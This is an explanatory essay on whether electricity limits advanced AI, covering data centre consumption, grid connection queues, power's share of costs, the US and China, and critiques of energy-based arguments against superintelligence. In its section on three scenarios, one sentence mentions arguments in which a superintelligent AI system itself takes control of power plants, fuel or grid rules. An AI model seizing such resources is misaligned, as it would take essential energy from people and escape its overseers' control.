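# Energy as a limit on advanced AI: who gets the supply, who controls it, and whether it grows

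## What would it mean for energy to limit AI?

Large artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, run in data centres, which are buildings that house thousands of computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Companies use these computers for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers requests. Both take electricity, and the amounts have risen fast enough in recent years to worry grid operators, governments and people who live near the data centres. The same electricity, and the fuels that generate much of it, also heat homes, move goods and keep food cold.

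Whether energy limits AI depends largely on what "limit" means. It could mean a delay, such as a company waiting four years for a grid connection. A milder limit is a higher price, where a company gets all the power it wants but pays twice as much as before. It could also mean a physical ceiling, such as how much heat the planet can shed, which is far above present use. The consequences of a limit are also uncertain. People might go short of energy, the owners of AI might end up controlling the sources, or demand might make the supply grow.

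### From electricity to computation and heat

Electricity reaches a large data centre at high voltage. Transformers step the voltage down, power supplies turn alternating current into direct current, and the current arrives at the processors at around one volt. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Each calculation consists of transistors switching on and off. Every switch moves a little electric charge through a resistance, which turns the charge's energy into heat. The output holds almost no energy, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity gives off about 100 MW of heat.

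Data centres need electricity for the fans, pumps and chillers that remove heat, as well as for the computing equipment. *Energy demand from AI*, part of an April 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that servers use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average, storage about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling's share varies most, from about 7% at efficient "hyperscale" sites, the very large kind that the biggest technology companies run, to more than 30% at some smaller company-owned ones. Cutting that share from 30% to 7% would free 23 MW of every 100 MW for computing without a new power line.

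AI hardware has made the heat problem worse by packing more power into less space. A server rack is a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of its April 2026 report, one advanced rack could have the peak power demand of 65 households by 2027, and AI data centres have to remove as much heat from each rack as 30 gas boilers produce.

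### Power and energy

Power is a rate of use, and its unit is the watt. Energy is the amount used over time, in kilowatt-hours on a household bill or terawatt-hours (TWh) for a country. A 1 gigawatt (GW) site, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, that runs all year uses:

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 TWh

The IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* puts a conventional data centre at 10 to 25 MW and a hyperscale AI data centre at 100 MW or more, with the latter using as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. By the same ratio, the 1 GW site would use as much as a million households.

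Multiplying data centres' announced gigawatts by the 8,760 hours in a year overstates the energy they use, sometimes by a factor of two. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average draw of 55 GW. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*, citing the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, puts their total capacity at about 120 GW. The two figures don't cover quite the same year, but even with another year of fast growth the centres would use only about half of what that capacity could take. Operators fill new buildings with servers gradually, and they often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first.

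A grid can have plenty of energy over a year and still lack power at a particular hour. In South Australia and California, wholesale electricity prices were below zero in around 20% of hours in the first half of 2026, meaning sellers paid buyers to take electricity, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). During the European heatwaves that June, the gap between the midday low and the evening peak reached $600 per megawatt-hour in several markets. Firm capacity, the generating capacity that grid operators can rely on when demand is highest, is scarce in the evening. A data centre that runs day and night needs firm capacity, so surplus solar power at noon does little for it unless someone stores that power.

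### Binding constraints and expensive inputs

A binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output at once, while more of the other inputs would not. Take an imaginary company that needs only chips and power. Each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1 kilowatt. The number of chips the company can run is then

chips running = min(chips owned, power available ÷ 1 kilowatt)

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and has a 60 MW connection, which is enough to run 60,000 of them. One more megawatt would let it run another 1,000 chips, while another 1,000 chips would only add to the 40,000 already idle. Power is what limits the company's computing. If it instead had 60,000 chips and 100 MW, extra power would be worth nothing to it, and it would need more chips.

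In practice, the ratio of chips to power is less rigid than this. Operators can run chips more slowly on less power, and newer chips do more work per watt, so a company short of power can partly make up for it by buying better hardware. AI still needs both chips and power, but that does not show which of them limits output today.

An input can also be expensive without binding. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a site that draws 100 MW all year has an electricity bill of about $44 million. If the price doubles, the bill rises to $88 million, but an owner whose computing brings in a billion dollars will pay it and run every chip as before. Electricity can also be cheap and still bind, because a utility may charge a modest regulated tariff but have no capacity to connect a new customer until 2030. An input binds when money cannot buy more of it within the time that matters to the buyer.

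Whether energy limits AI depends on the time period. The IEA notes that a data centre can be operating within two to three years, while the wider energy system takes longer to plan and build. Almost any energy shortage limits AI over a few months, but over ten years high prices lead to new power plants, and the shortage becomes an added cost.

In 2026, memory for AI chips is scarce, and so are gas turbines, transformers and grid connections. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) quotes the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* as listing chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment as the bottlenecks. The shortage that limits a project can differ from site to site. A developer in Virginia may be waiting for power while a competitor elsewhere has a finished, connected building that is half empty for lack of memory.

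### The present scale

In its April 2026 report, the IEA put the electricity use of all data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year when world electricity demand grew by 3%. It projected about 950 TWh for 2030, or around 3% of world electricity. According to Asianet Newsable, the agency raised the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh in November. That revision is small compared with the uncertainty about 2035, for which the IEA's 2025 scenarios ranged from about 700 TWh to more than 1,700 TWh.

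Data centres also handle e-mail, video, bank records and company databases. The IEA separates out AI-focused centres, whose consumption rose by 50% in 2025. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of slides for the IEA, showed them tripling their consumption between 2025 and 2030 while conventional centres add 40%. Combined with the totals for all data centres, 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030, these rates give a rough estimate of the split. If AI-focused centres used *a* TWh in 2025, then 3*a* + 1.4 × (485 − *a*) = 950, which makes *a* about 170 TWh in 2025 and a little over 500 in 2030. The growth rates are rounded, so either number could be off by some tens of TWh. But the implied rise of about 340 TWh is close to the extra 350 TWh a year for AI centres by 2030 that Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent* (2026) reported from the November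 outlook. On these numbers, AI-focused centres' share of the total rises from about a third to about half. The split is between kinds of building, and some AI work surely runs in conventional centres, so it measures AI's own consumption only approximately.

Electricity is only part of the energy people use. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's total energy supply passed 600 exajoules (EJ) in 2025, with fossil fuels providing 86% of it. This total measures primary energy, which is the energy in coal, oil, gas and other sources before conversion. One TWh is 0.0036 EJ. Over a year, 600 EJ is an average of about 19 terawatts (TW), compared with 0.055 TW for all data centres.

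| Quantity, 2025 | Energy over the year | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres (rough estimate) | 170 TWh | 0.02 TW |
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 0.055 TW |
| World electricity use | 28,600 TWh | 3.3 TW |
| World primary energy | over 600 EJ (about 167,000 TWh) | 19 TW |

Data centres use 1.7% of the world's electricity and, counting only the energy in that electricity, 0.3% of its primary energy. The second figure somewhat understates their share because it leaves out the energy lost in generating electricity from fuel. About two-thirds of fossil energy is lost during combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. If every data centre ran on power plants with losses of that size, generating their 485 TWh would take about 0.9% of the world's primary energy. The world's supply grew by more than that in 2025 alone.

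Data centres' small share of global electricity use can hide heavy local use and unmet demand. According to the IEA, data centres take around 20% of the metered electricity in Ireland and 25% of the supply in Virginia, and households there buy from the same grids. The IEA's projections also already allow for bottlenecks, so a figure of 950 or 1,000 TWh is an estimate of what data centres will manage to obtain, which may be well below what their owners would use if connections were instant. Low consumption is therefore equally consistent with energy hardly mattering to AI and with energy severely limiting it.

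Most energy use is also outside the electricity market for now. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026), citing the November outlook, reports that electricity made up 23% of final energy consumption in 2025. A diesel tractor does not compete with a data centre for power, though a gas-heated home competes indirectly with a data centre that runs on gas turbines. More household energy use will compete with data centres as people switch to heat pumps and electric cars.

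### Three scenarios

**Monopolised supply** means AI uses so much of the available energy that people go short. Companies might outbid everyone else, or someone might take the energy by force. **Captured supply** means those who run AI gain control of power plants, fuel, sites or grid rules, however much energy they use. In some arguments about superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work), the AI system itself gains that control. **Spurred-on supply**, the hopeful scenario, means AI's demand, or research and labour by AI systems, makes energy production grow or improve.

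An invented grid shows how the three differ and how they combine. Let it start with 100 units of supply.

| | Total supply | AI's use | Everyone else's use | Supply under AI firms' control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| Monopolised | 100 | 30 | 70 | 5 |
| Captured | 100 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| Spurred-on | 130 | 30 | 100 | 5 |
| All at once | 130 | 50 | 80 | 60 |

In the bottom row, AI has increased the energy supply by 30%, but people have less energy than they started with and depend on AI companies for part of it. Optimists could cite the first column and pessimists the third, and both would be using accurate figures.

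The test for monopolised supply is how much energy everyone else gets, and at what price. AI's share of the total is a poor guide because it also more than doubles in the spurred-on row (from 10% to 23%), where everyone else gains. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that the world will use 33,600 TWh of electricity in 2030. Subtracting the 950 TWh for data centres leaves all other users with about a sixth more than in 2025. The IEA's forecasts therefore do not show AI monopolising supply, though global figures can hide local shortages. The agency mentions remote communities in Latin America and Africa that live with severe power scarcity while new data centres add to the competition for local supply.

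To blame AI for an energy shortage, we have to show that people would have had more energy without AI. In 2026, Bangladesh and Pakistan cut their electricity use after the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz removed nearly a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas supply, while major economies managed to adapt. A shortage in which AI priced people out of energy would look much like this, but AI did not cause this one.

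Evidence of captured supply is found in ownership records, contracts, and the rules on who loses power first in an emergency, and almost none of it is in consumption statistics. Technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate power purchase agreements for renewables in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. These are long-term contracts for a plant's output, and the buyer usually doesn't own the plant. Behind-the-meter supply, which is generated on the user's own site and doesn't pass through the public grid, is closer to control. The IEA expects perhaps 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030. Even 27 GW running at full capacity all year would produce only about 0.7% of the world's electricity, so by this measure capture is at an early stage, if it is under way at all.

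Whether AI's demand has increased the energy supply depends on what would have been built anyway. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, said in April 2026 that AI was still an "energy taker" but was becoming an "energy maker". The agency pointed to agreements between data centre operators and developers of small nuclear reactors, which had grown from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW. These agreements are conditional, and the reactors have yet to generate anything. Better evidence would be plants that would not exist without AI's money, and falling costs that benefit other buyers too. A technology company that contracts for the output of an existing reactor adds nothing to supply unless the reactor would otherwise have closed. If it pays for a new reactor and reserves all the output for thirty years, it adds to the total supply, but other buyers get none of the new output during that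 time.

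## Is electricity what holds AI back today?

Many people who run AI companies think electricity is holding AI back. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Both companies would gain from faster permits for power plants, so their word should not settle the question. Low electricity consumption is consistent with either answer. How long buyers who can pay must wait for power, and whether chips sit unused in the meantime, are more useful measures.

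### The wait for a connection

Before a data centre or power plant in the United States can join the grid, the grid operator must simulate the hours of peak demand with it connected. If a line or transformer would overload, someone has to build an upgrade first. Works in Progress reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. A data centre takes two or three years to build. At the 2023 pace, if construction began when the plant meant to supply it applied for a connection, the data centre could stand finished for about two years before the plant delivered any power.

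Data centres wait in a separate queue that works in much the same way, and many of the projects in it will never be built. ERCOT, the grid that supplies about 90% of Texas's electricity, had 143.5 GW of data centres waiting in October 2025, compared with a record demand of 85.9 GW from all its customers. Joining a queue costs developers almost nothing and operators process requests in order of arrival, so developers apply before they have customers, or apply in several places for one project. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests made since 2000. The 143.5 GW is therefore poor evidence of how much power data centres need. The queue still delays serious projects, and a withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of projects further back, because those studies assumed grid upgrades that the withdrawn project would have required.

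The simulations look at peak demand, which lasts a few hours a year. Outside those hours, much of the system is idle. In ERCOT, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the US grid would have room for another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. For a site with a steady load, that equals 22 hours a year at zero power or 44 hours at half power. Such a small cut for so much capacity suggests that a good part of the shortage comes from the rules for connecting and from how data centres operate. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Training needs high, sustained power, and even with 76 GW available nationally, a particular site may lack the power line it needs.

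Firm capacity is also getting tighter. ERCOT forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. PJM, the largest US grid, which runs from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, failed in 2025 to buy enough future capacity for its projected demand. MishTalk's *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?* cites a forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF of 31 GW of data centres in PJM by 2030. The US government's energy statisticians expect 28.7 GW of new generation there over the same period. Comparing the two figures overstates the shortfall if the 31 GW includes data centres that are already running. But some of the new generation is probably solar, which supplies little power during an evening peak.

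Developers who don't want to wait can generate their own power, but so many are trying that the equipment is now scarce too. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. A site without grid backup needs spare generators, and the agency calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand. It doubts that on-site gas is a faster way to power data centres at scale. By April 2026, only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects it tracks by satellite in the United States had started clearing land or building. Supplies of transformers and power electronics are also strained, partly because the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and the IEA expects another fourfold rise by 2027.

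### What power costs compared with everything else

The main argument on the other side starts from the budget of a data centre. Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a typical US site with 1 GW of computing equipment, spreading the price of servers and buildings over their working lives. The total comes to $8.5 billion a year. In the model the equipment draws 71% of its rated power on average, cooling and other overheads add 14%, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. From these inputs, the electricity bill is

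1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $0.59 billion

or about 7% of the total. Even if the price of electricity tripled, the cost of running the site would rise by only 14%. Most of the other $7.9 billion goes on chips and buildings, which cost the owner the same whether or not they run.

The equipment that generates and delivers the power is cheap by the same standard. The investment research firm Bernstein estimates that generators and turbines make up about 6% of a data centre's capital cost and transformers about 5%, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Its dollar figures imply a total of just over $30 billion per gigawatt, of which generators and turbines account for around $2 billion.

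Developers' behaviour is consistent with these numbers. When xAI's data centre in Memphis first came online in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which has 1.4 GW of computing capacity, is off-grid. It runs on more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, or at least 2.1 GW in total, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. The campus needs about 1.6 GW if Epoch's 14% for overheads is included, so OpenAI has bought roughly a third more capacity than necessary, which is near the bottom of the IEA's range.

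A small cost share doesn't show that the power is available to buy. If factories can make only a limited number of turbines a year, a rich buyer gets one that someone else would have had, and the total stays the same. Over time, buyers can pay for substitutes, such as OpenAI's piston engines, and for new factories. Forecasters disagree about how quickly this will happen. In *US Grid Constraints*, also from SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect that by 2028 more than half of the data centre capacity added in the US each year will have its own generation, and their subtitle raises the possibility of more than 40 GW by then. The top of the IEA's range for the whole world in 2030 is 27 GW.

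Epoch AI has come to see power as less of a constraint on AI. In an earlier analysis, it expected companies to get the chips and capital they needed but to run into power constraints by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. In December 2025, four of its researchers published an essay, listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, with the subtitle "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think." In his July 2026 guide, Ostrovsky writes that the United States will "probably" keep up with demand, because anyone who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. Projected demand has grown over the same period. In 2025, Epoch AI thought more than 50 GW of US AI capacity was plausible by 2030. Ostrovsky's figure is 100 GW if the trend continues, not far below the 120 GW that all of US industry used on average in 2025.

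### Whether chips are waiting for power

Chips are also in short supply, and the worst shortage at present is in high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. The IEA expects that shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Without this memory, a company cannot get finished AI chips, however much electricity it has.

If power were the tighter limit across the industry, chips without power would be piling up. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other equipment. If that requirement doubled during 2025, in line with recent growth, it averaged about 22 GW over the year. At the 71% utilisation in Epoch's cost model, the chips would have drawn about 15 GW. AI-focused data centres used an estimated 170 TWh that year, an average of about 19 GW. This rough comparison suggests that most of the chips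 companies bought in 2025 were probably running.

The estimates are so imprecise that a fifth of the chips could be in storage without being detected. Companies that expect to lack power also order fewer chips, so a power shortage could reduce sales without creating a stockpile of unused chips. Still, the check is evidence against the idea that electricity was already the main limit in 2025.

### 125 tokens or 44,500

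*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) presents a much-simplified version of the case against an energy limit. A token is a fragment of a word, typically three or four characters, and language models read and write text one token at a time. The paper compares the number of tokens people use with the number that AI's electricity could produce.

The paper puts worldwide use in mid-2024 at 10¹² tokens a day, which is 125 tokens, or about a paragraph, for each of 8 billion people. It calculates capacity by dividing the 65 TWh that AI used in the United States in 2024 by 0.0005 watt-hours per token, which gives 1.3 × 10¹⁷ tokens a year, or 44,500 per person per day. Because this capacity is about 350 times actual use, the paper infers that the binding constraint in 2024 was the deployment of hardware, not energy.

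The inference doesn't work, because the 65 TWh is electricity that AI had already used, not a reserve available for more chips. At 0.0005 watt-hours each, 10¹² tokens a day would take only 0.18 TWh a year, leaving more than 99% of the electricity unexplained. Some of it went into training, which the paper estimates at 30% to 40% of AI's electricity. But chips of some kind used all of it, so most of the gap must come from errors in the inputs or from AI work that the token count leaves out.

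The inputs are very uncertain. The same paper's figures put global use by mid-2025 at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ tokens a day, or 1,250 to 12,500 per person. Google's models alone were processing 980 trillion a month, or about 4,000 per person per day. Energy per token ranges from 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours depending on the model. Given these ranges and the 2024 electricity figure, capacity could be anywhere from slightly less than use to 180 times use. One assumption understates capacity, because the paper divides US electricity by the world's population although the United States hosts only 50% to 60% of AI computing. Worldwide capacity would be nearly twice as large.

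Developers complain about the difficulty of getting power to a given site in a given year, which a yearly total would not capture even with perfect inputs. Hardware may well have been the tighter limit in 2024, as the paper claims, but comparing 125 with 44,500 does not support that claim.

### Efficiency and the rebound effect

When power is short, a company can still do more work by using less energy per task. The IEA finds that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. If AI answered every conventional internet search with a simple text reply, the replies would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

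Better chips account for only a small part of this gain. Epoch estimates that hardware efficiency improves by about 40% a year, so a tenfold gain in one year requires another factor of about seven from software and from smaller models that perform as well as older, larger ones. The largest data centres show a similar rate of hardware improvement. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Those rates are factors of 2.3 and 3.3 a year, so computing capacity per watt has grown by 43% a year.

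Despite these gains, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. The big providers reported three times as many active users, and the kinds of task also changed. Generating video, or running an agent through a long series of steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. When a user moves from a chatbot to a task that takes 1,000 times the energy, the increase cancels three years of tenfold improvements. If the kinds of task had stayed the same while the energy per task fell to a tenth, the number of tasks would have had to rise fifteenfold (1.5 ÷ 0.1), or fivefold per user.

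Part of the growth may be a rebound effect, in which efficiency makes a service cheaper and people use more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this in 1865, when more efficient steam engines had made coal worth burning in industries that had never used it, and England's coal consumption soared. Whether a rebound wipes out the saving depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price and the energy of a task both fall to a tenth, and call the elasticity *ε*. Then

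change in use = 10^*ε*  and  change in total energy = 10^(*ε* − 1)

With an elasticity of 0.7, use grows fivefold and total energy halves. With 1.2, use grows almost sixteenfold and total energy rises by 58%.

Litowitz and colleagues believe that the elasticity of demand for AI is above 1. They write that demand exploded after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model in January 2025 that ran at about a tenth of the usual cost. But demand was already growing quickly and models were also becoming more useful, so one episode can't establish the elasticity. Ostrovsky gives a different reason why savings have not reduced energy use. Developers have used them to build much larger models, which are more capable and attract more customers. That would raise energy use even if lower prices did not increase demand.

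In earlier years, companies cut energy use by moving work from inefficient server rooms to modern cloud sites. *AI data center energy in 2026* points out that the big AI developers can't save energy this way because they start in efficient hyperscale sites.

### A model of US demand to 2050

To see how efficiency and demand might play out over decades, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added an AI computing sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM). GCAM is a model of energy, the economy and land use that finds the prices at which supply and demand balance. The researchers, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), ran it for the United States. They calculate AI's electricity use in year *t* as

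E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

where S is the amount of computing and γ is the energy per calculation, including cooling and other overheads. The researchers set γ themselves. GCAM works out S from people's incomes and the price of computing, using elasticities that the researchers also chose. In the baseline, a 1% rise in income raises demand for AI computing by 2.5%, and a 1% rise in price lowers it by 0.7%.

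| Scenario | Assumption | Electricity for AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Energy per calculation never improves | 420 TWh in 2030, 830 TWh in 2050 (about 10% of US electricity) |
| Rapid efficiency | Performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035 | Falls to levels the researchers call implausibly low |
| Slow efficiency | Performance rises by about 180% per decade | Below the baseline, by a smaller margin |
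| Price elasticity | −0.2 or −1.2 in place of −0.7 | Within 5% of the baseline |
| Income elasticity | 3.5 in place of 2.5 | Up to about 150% above the baseline by mid-century |

The baseline is less pessimistic than it looks because it assumes that computing grows slowly. It holds energy per calculation fixed, so computing grows exactly as fast as electricity use, which rises from 420 to 830 TWh over 20 years, or 3.5% a year. The computing used to train the most advanced models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Growth will surely slow at some point, but a drop to 3.5% by 2030 would be abrupt.

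Slow growth in computing also explains the strange result for rapid efficiency. Doubling efficiency every 2.34 years means improving it by 34% a year, less than the 40% that Epoch measures in actual hardware. Electricity use still falls to implausible lows because computing grows so little in the model. I would therefore put little weight on the figure for 2050, and Kim and colleagues present the scenarios as a map of conditions rather than a forecast.

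In the study's model, changing the price elasticity barely affects electricity use, probably because the price of computing changes little. This fits with electricity being a small part of AI's costs, and it suggests that more expensive electricity alone would do little to slow AI. The study leaves out the limits of local grids, so its results don't show whether grid connections would slow AI instead.

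### The United States and China

China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW, according to figures OpenAI gave the White House in 2025 when it asked for 100 GW of new capacity a year. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce less over a year than the same capacity of gas or nuclear power, but that explains only part of the eightfold difference. American utilities are also out of practice at expanding supply, because US electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year on average for two decades. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cited that slow growth in 2025 when it argued that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

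China isn't ahead in computing, though it should be if electricity were the main limit on AI. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses its own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, by Epoch's estimate of November 2026. One site can't represent a country, but ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that American data centres are much more cost-efficient than Chinese ones, although China has cheaper electricity. Power is about 7% of the cost of an American site, so even free electricity could not make up for much worse chips.

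China's lead in building power plants would matter more if the country could make or buy enough good chips. Its developers could then fill new data centres while American developers waited for grid connections.

### Where electricity binds, and for how long

In smaller rich countries, electricity limits how much AI computing can be built. Epoch compares 30 GW, the top of its range for US AI data centres by late 2027, with the average output of each country's power plants. That 30 GW is about 5% of average output in the US and 2.5% in China, but 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain. Japan, France and Britain can host a few gigawatt-scale sites, but to match the American build-out they would have to rebuild their power systems, which would usually take well over a decade.

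In the United States, a lack of electricity limits AI at particular data centers, but the industry as a whole is short of memory chips. Until that shortage ends, an extra gigawatt of power in Virginia would mostly change which company uses the available chips. Similarly, Epoch AI judged that if a national project pooled the country's AI computing, power would not be a bottleneck for a while compared with chips.

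The risk looks greater from 2028 to about 2031. Memory may be easier to get by then, but ERCOT expects to run short of power, and many of the power plants now joining the queue will not yet be connected. The severity depends on demand, which nobody can forecast well. *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, expects data centres to take between 9% and 17% of US generation by 2030, and that its estimates are about 60% higher than two years earlier. On-site gas and some flexibility at peak hours could plausibly cover the gap at 9%, but at 17% electricity could well become the main limit on American AI for several years, until new plants and lines catch up.

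## Does the energy cost of computing rule out superintelligence?

New plants and power lines can end a shortage like that. Some scientists have argued that energy sets a much harder limit, because a computer as intelligent as a person would use more power than humanity could spare. In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 TW, within a factor of two of all the power humanity used. He put the brain's power use at about 10 W and estimated that computers would need 40 doublings of efficiency to match it, which would take about 120 years.

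Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, tried to work out what Krauss had assumed. The average computer of the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation, so Krauss's 10 TW would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than most estimates of what the brain does. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, uses about 0.7 picojoules per operation, according to figures in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). H100s could do the same number of operations a second on about 280 MW, less than some single data centres draw today. Part of the drop from 10 TW comes from comparing an average computer with one of the best.

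### The Erasi equation

Two neuroscientists revived the argument with much larger numbers. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, start from the idea that a superintelligence must match the computation of human brains, and that silicon computes far less efficiently than brains do. They put this into what they call the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

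E = E_brain × *f* × G × *s*

| Input | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| E_brain | Power of one human brain | 12 W | Estimates of the brain's energy use |
| *f* | How much more energy computers use than brains for the same computation | 2.7 × 10¹³ | A detailed brain simulation |
| G | Number of people the machine has to match | 8 × 10⁹, or 1 | World population in 2022, or a single person |
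| *s* | Margin by which it has to beat them | 3 | A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's |

The equation gives two results, one for a machine that outdoes all of humanity and one for a machine that outdoes a single person:

12 W × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 = 7.78 × 10²⁴ W

12 W × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W

The first is about 2% of the Sun's output, and the second is roughly 50 times the world's primary energy use. Stiefel and Coggan concluded that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on present-day chips. They did not call it impossible in principle, and they suggested that machines built from organic molecules might one day compute as efficiently as brains.

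G and *s* are loose guesses, as the paper partly acknowledges. Ten people working together do not produce ten times the output of one, so counting every brain on Earth probably overstates what a machine would have to match. The chimpanzee comparison could also support the opposite conclusion. If tripling brain size was enough to get from chimpanzees to people, a large gain in intelligence may require only a few times as much energy.

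### Where the efficiency factor comes from

Nearly all of the single-brain result comes from *f*. Stiefel and Coggan took it from the Blue Brain Project, which built digital copies of mouse brain tissue at the Swiss university EPFL. The project's supercomputer drew 270 kW for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in a circuit of 10 million neurons, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain. Scaling the power by the number of neurons gives 2.7 MW for a mouse brain, which has about ten times as many as the circuit, and 2.7 GW for a human brain, which has about a thousand times as many as a mouse brain.

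Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 W gives about 2.3 × 10⁸. The paper's figure is 9 × 10⁸, four times as much, and no step in it accounts for the difference. Stiefel and Coggan then multiply by 30,000 to correct for the slow running speed, which is fair because a simulation that ran as fast as a real brain would need about 30,000 times as much hardware running at once. Correcting the division lowers *f* to 6.8 × 10¹² and the two results to 1.9 × 10²⁴ W and 2.4 × 10¹⁴ W. The smaller result is still about 13 times the world's primary energy use, so the error hardly affects the conclusion.

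A more serious problem is that *f* combines how much arithmetic the simulation does with how efficiently the computer does it. The usual unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Scaling the simulation up to a human brain in real time would take about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The supercomputer performed about 5 billion FLOP per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100 chip working with less precise numbers. Better chips could therefore cut the energy by a factor of a few hundred, but any larger reduction has to come from needing less arithmetic.

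### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

Stiefel and Coggan's main premise is that a machine can equal human intelligence only by carrying out computations of the same complexity at the same rate. They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But no law of physics fixes how much arithmetic a mental task requires in the way that physics fixes the work needed to move a cart a given distance. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour, with billions of neurons active throughout, but takes a computer microseconds.

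The Blue Brain simulation is also an odd measure of the computation that intelligence needs. According to the Blue Brain Project's *FAQ*, modelling one neuron means solving around 20,000 differential equations, and the simulation advances in steps of a fortieth of a millisecond. That comes to 800 million equation updates per second for a cell that may fire once in that time. The project wanted this detail so that scientists could experiment on digital tissue as they would on real tissue. Its researchers later helped to build Neuron_Reduce, a tool that simplifies the neuron models so that they run much faster while preserving the relation between a neuron's inputs and outputs. This suggests that at least some of the detail makes little difference to the signals neurons send each other.

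The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends heavily on the level of detail. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts a mouse brain made of much simpler model neurons at around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The Blue Brain figures imply that simulating a mouse brain in real time would take over four million times as much. Nobody has yet built a working mouse mind at either level of detail, so the simple version may leave out something essential.

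Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this objection. They agree that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's biology, and that leaving out the biological detail might save a factor of 1,000. But they argue that very simple model neurons won't be enough, because real neurons also process information in their branches, proteins and genes. They may be right about what it takes to reproduce a neuron, but that doesn't show that a machine needs to reproduce neurons to think well.

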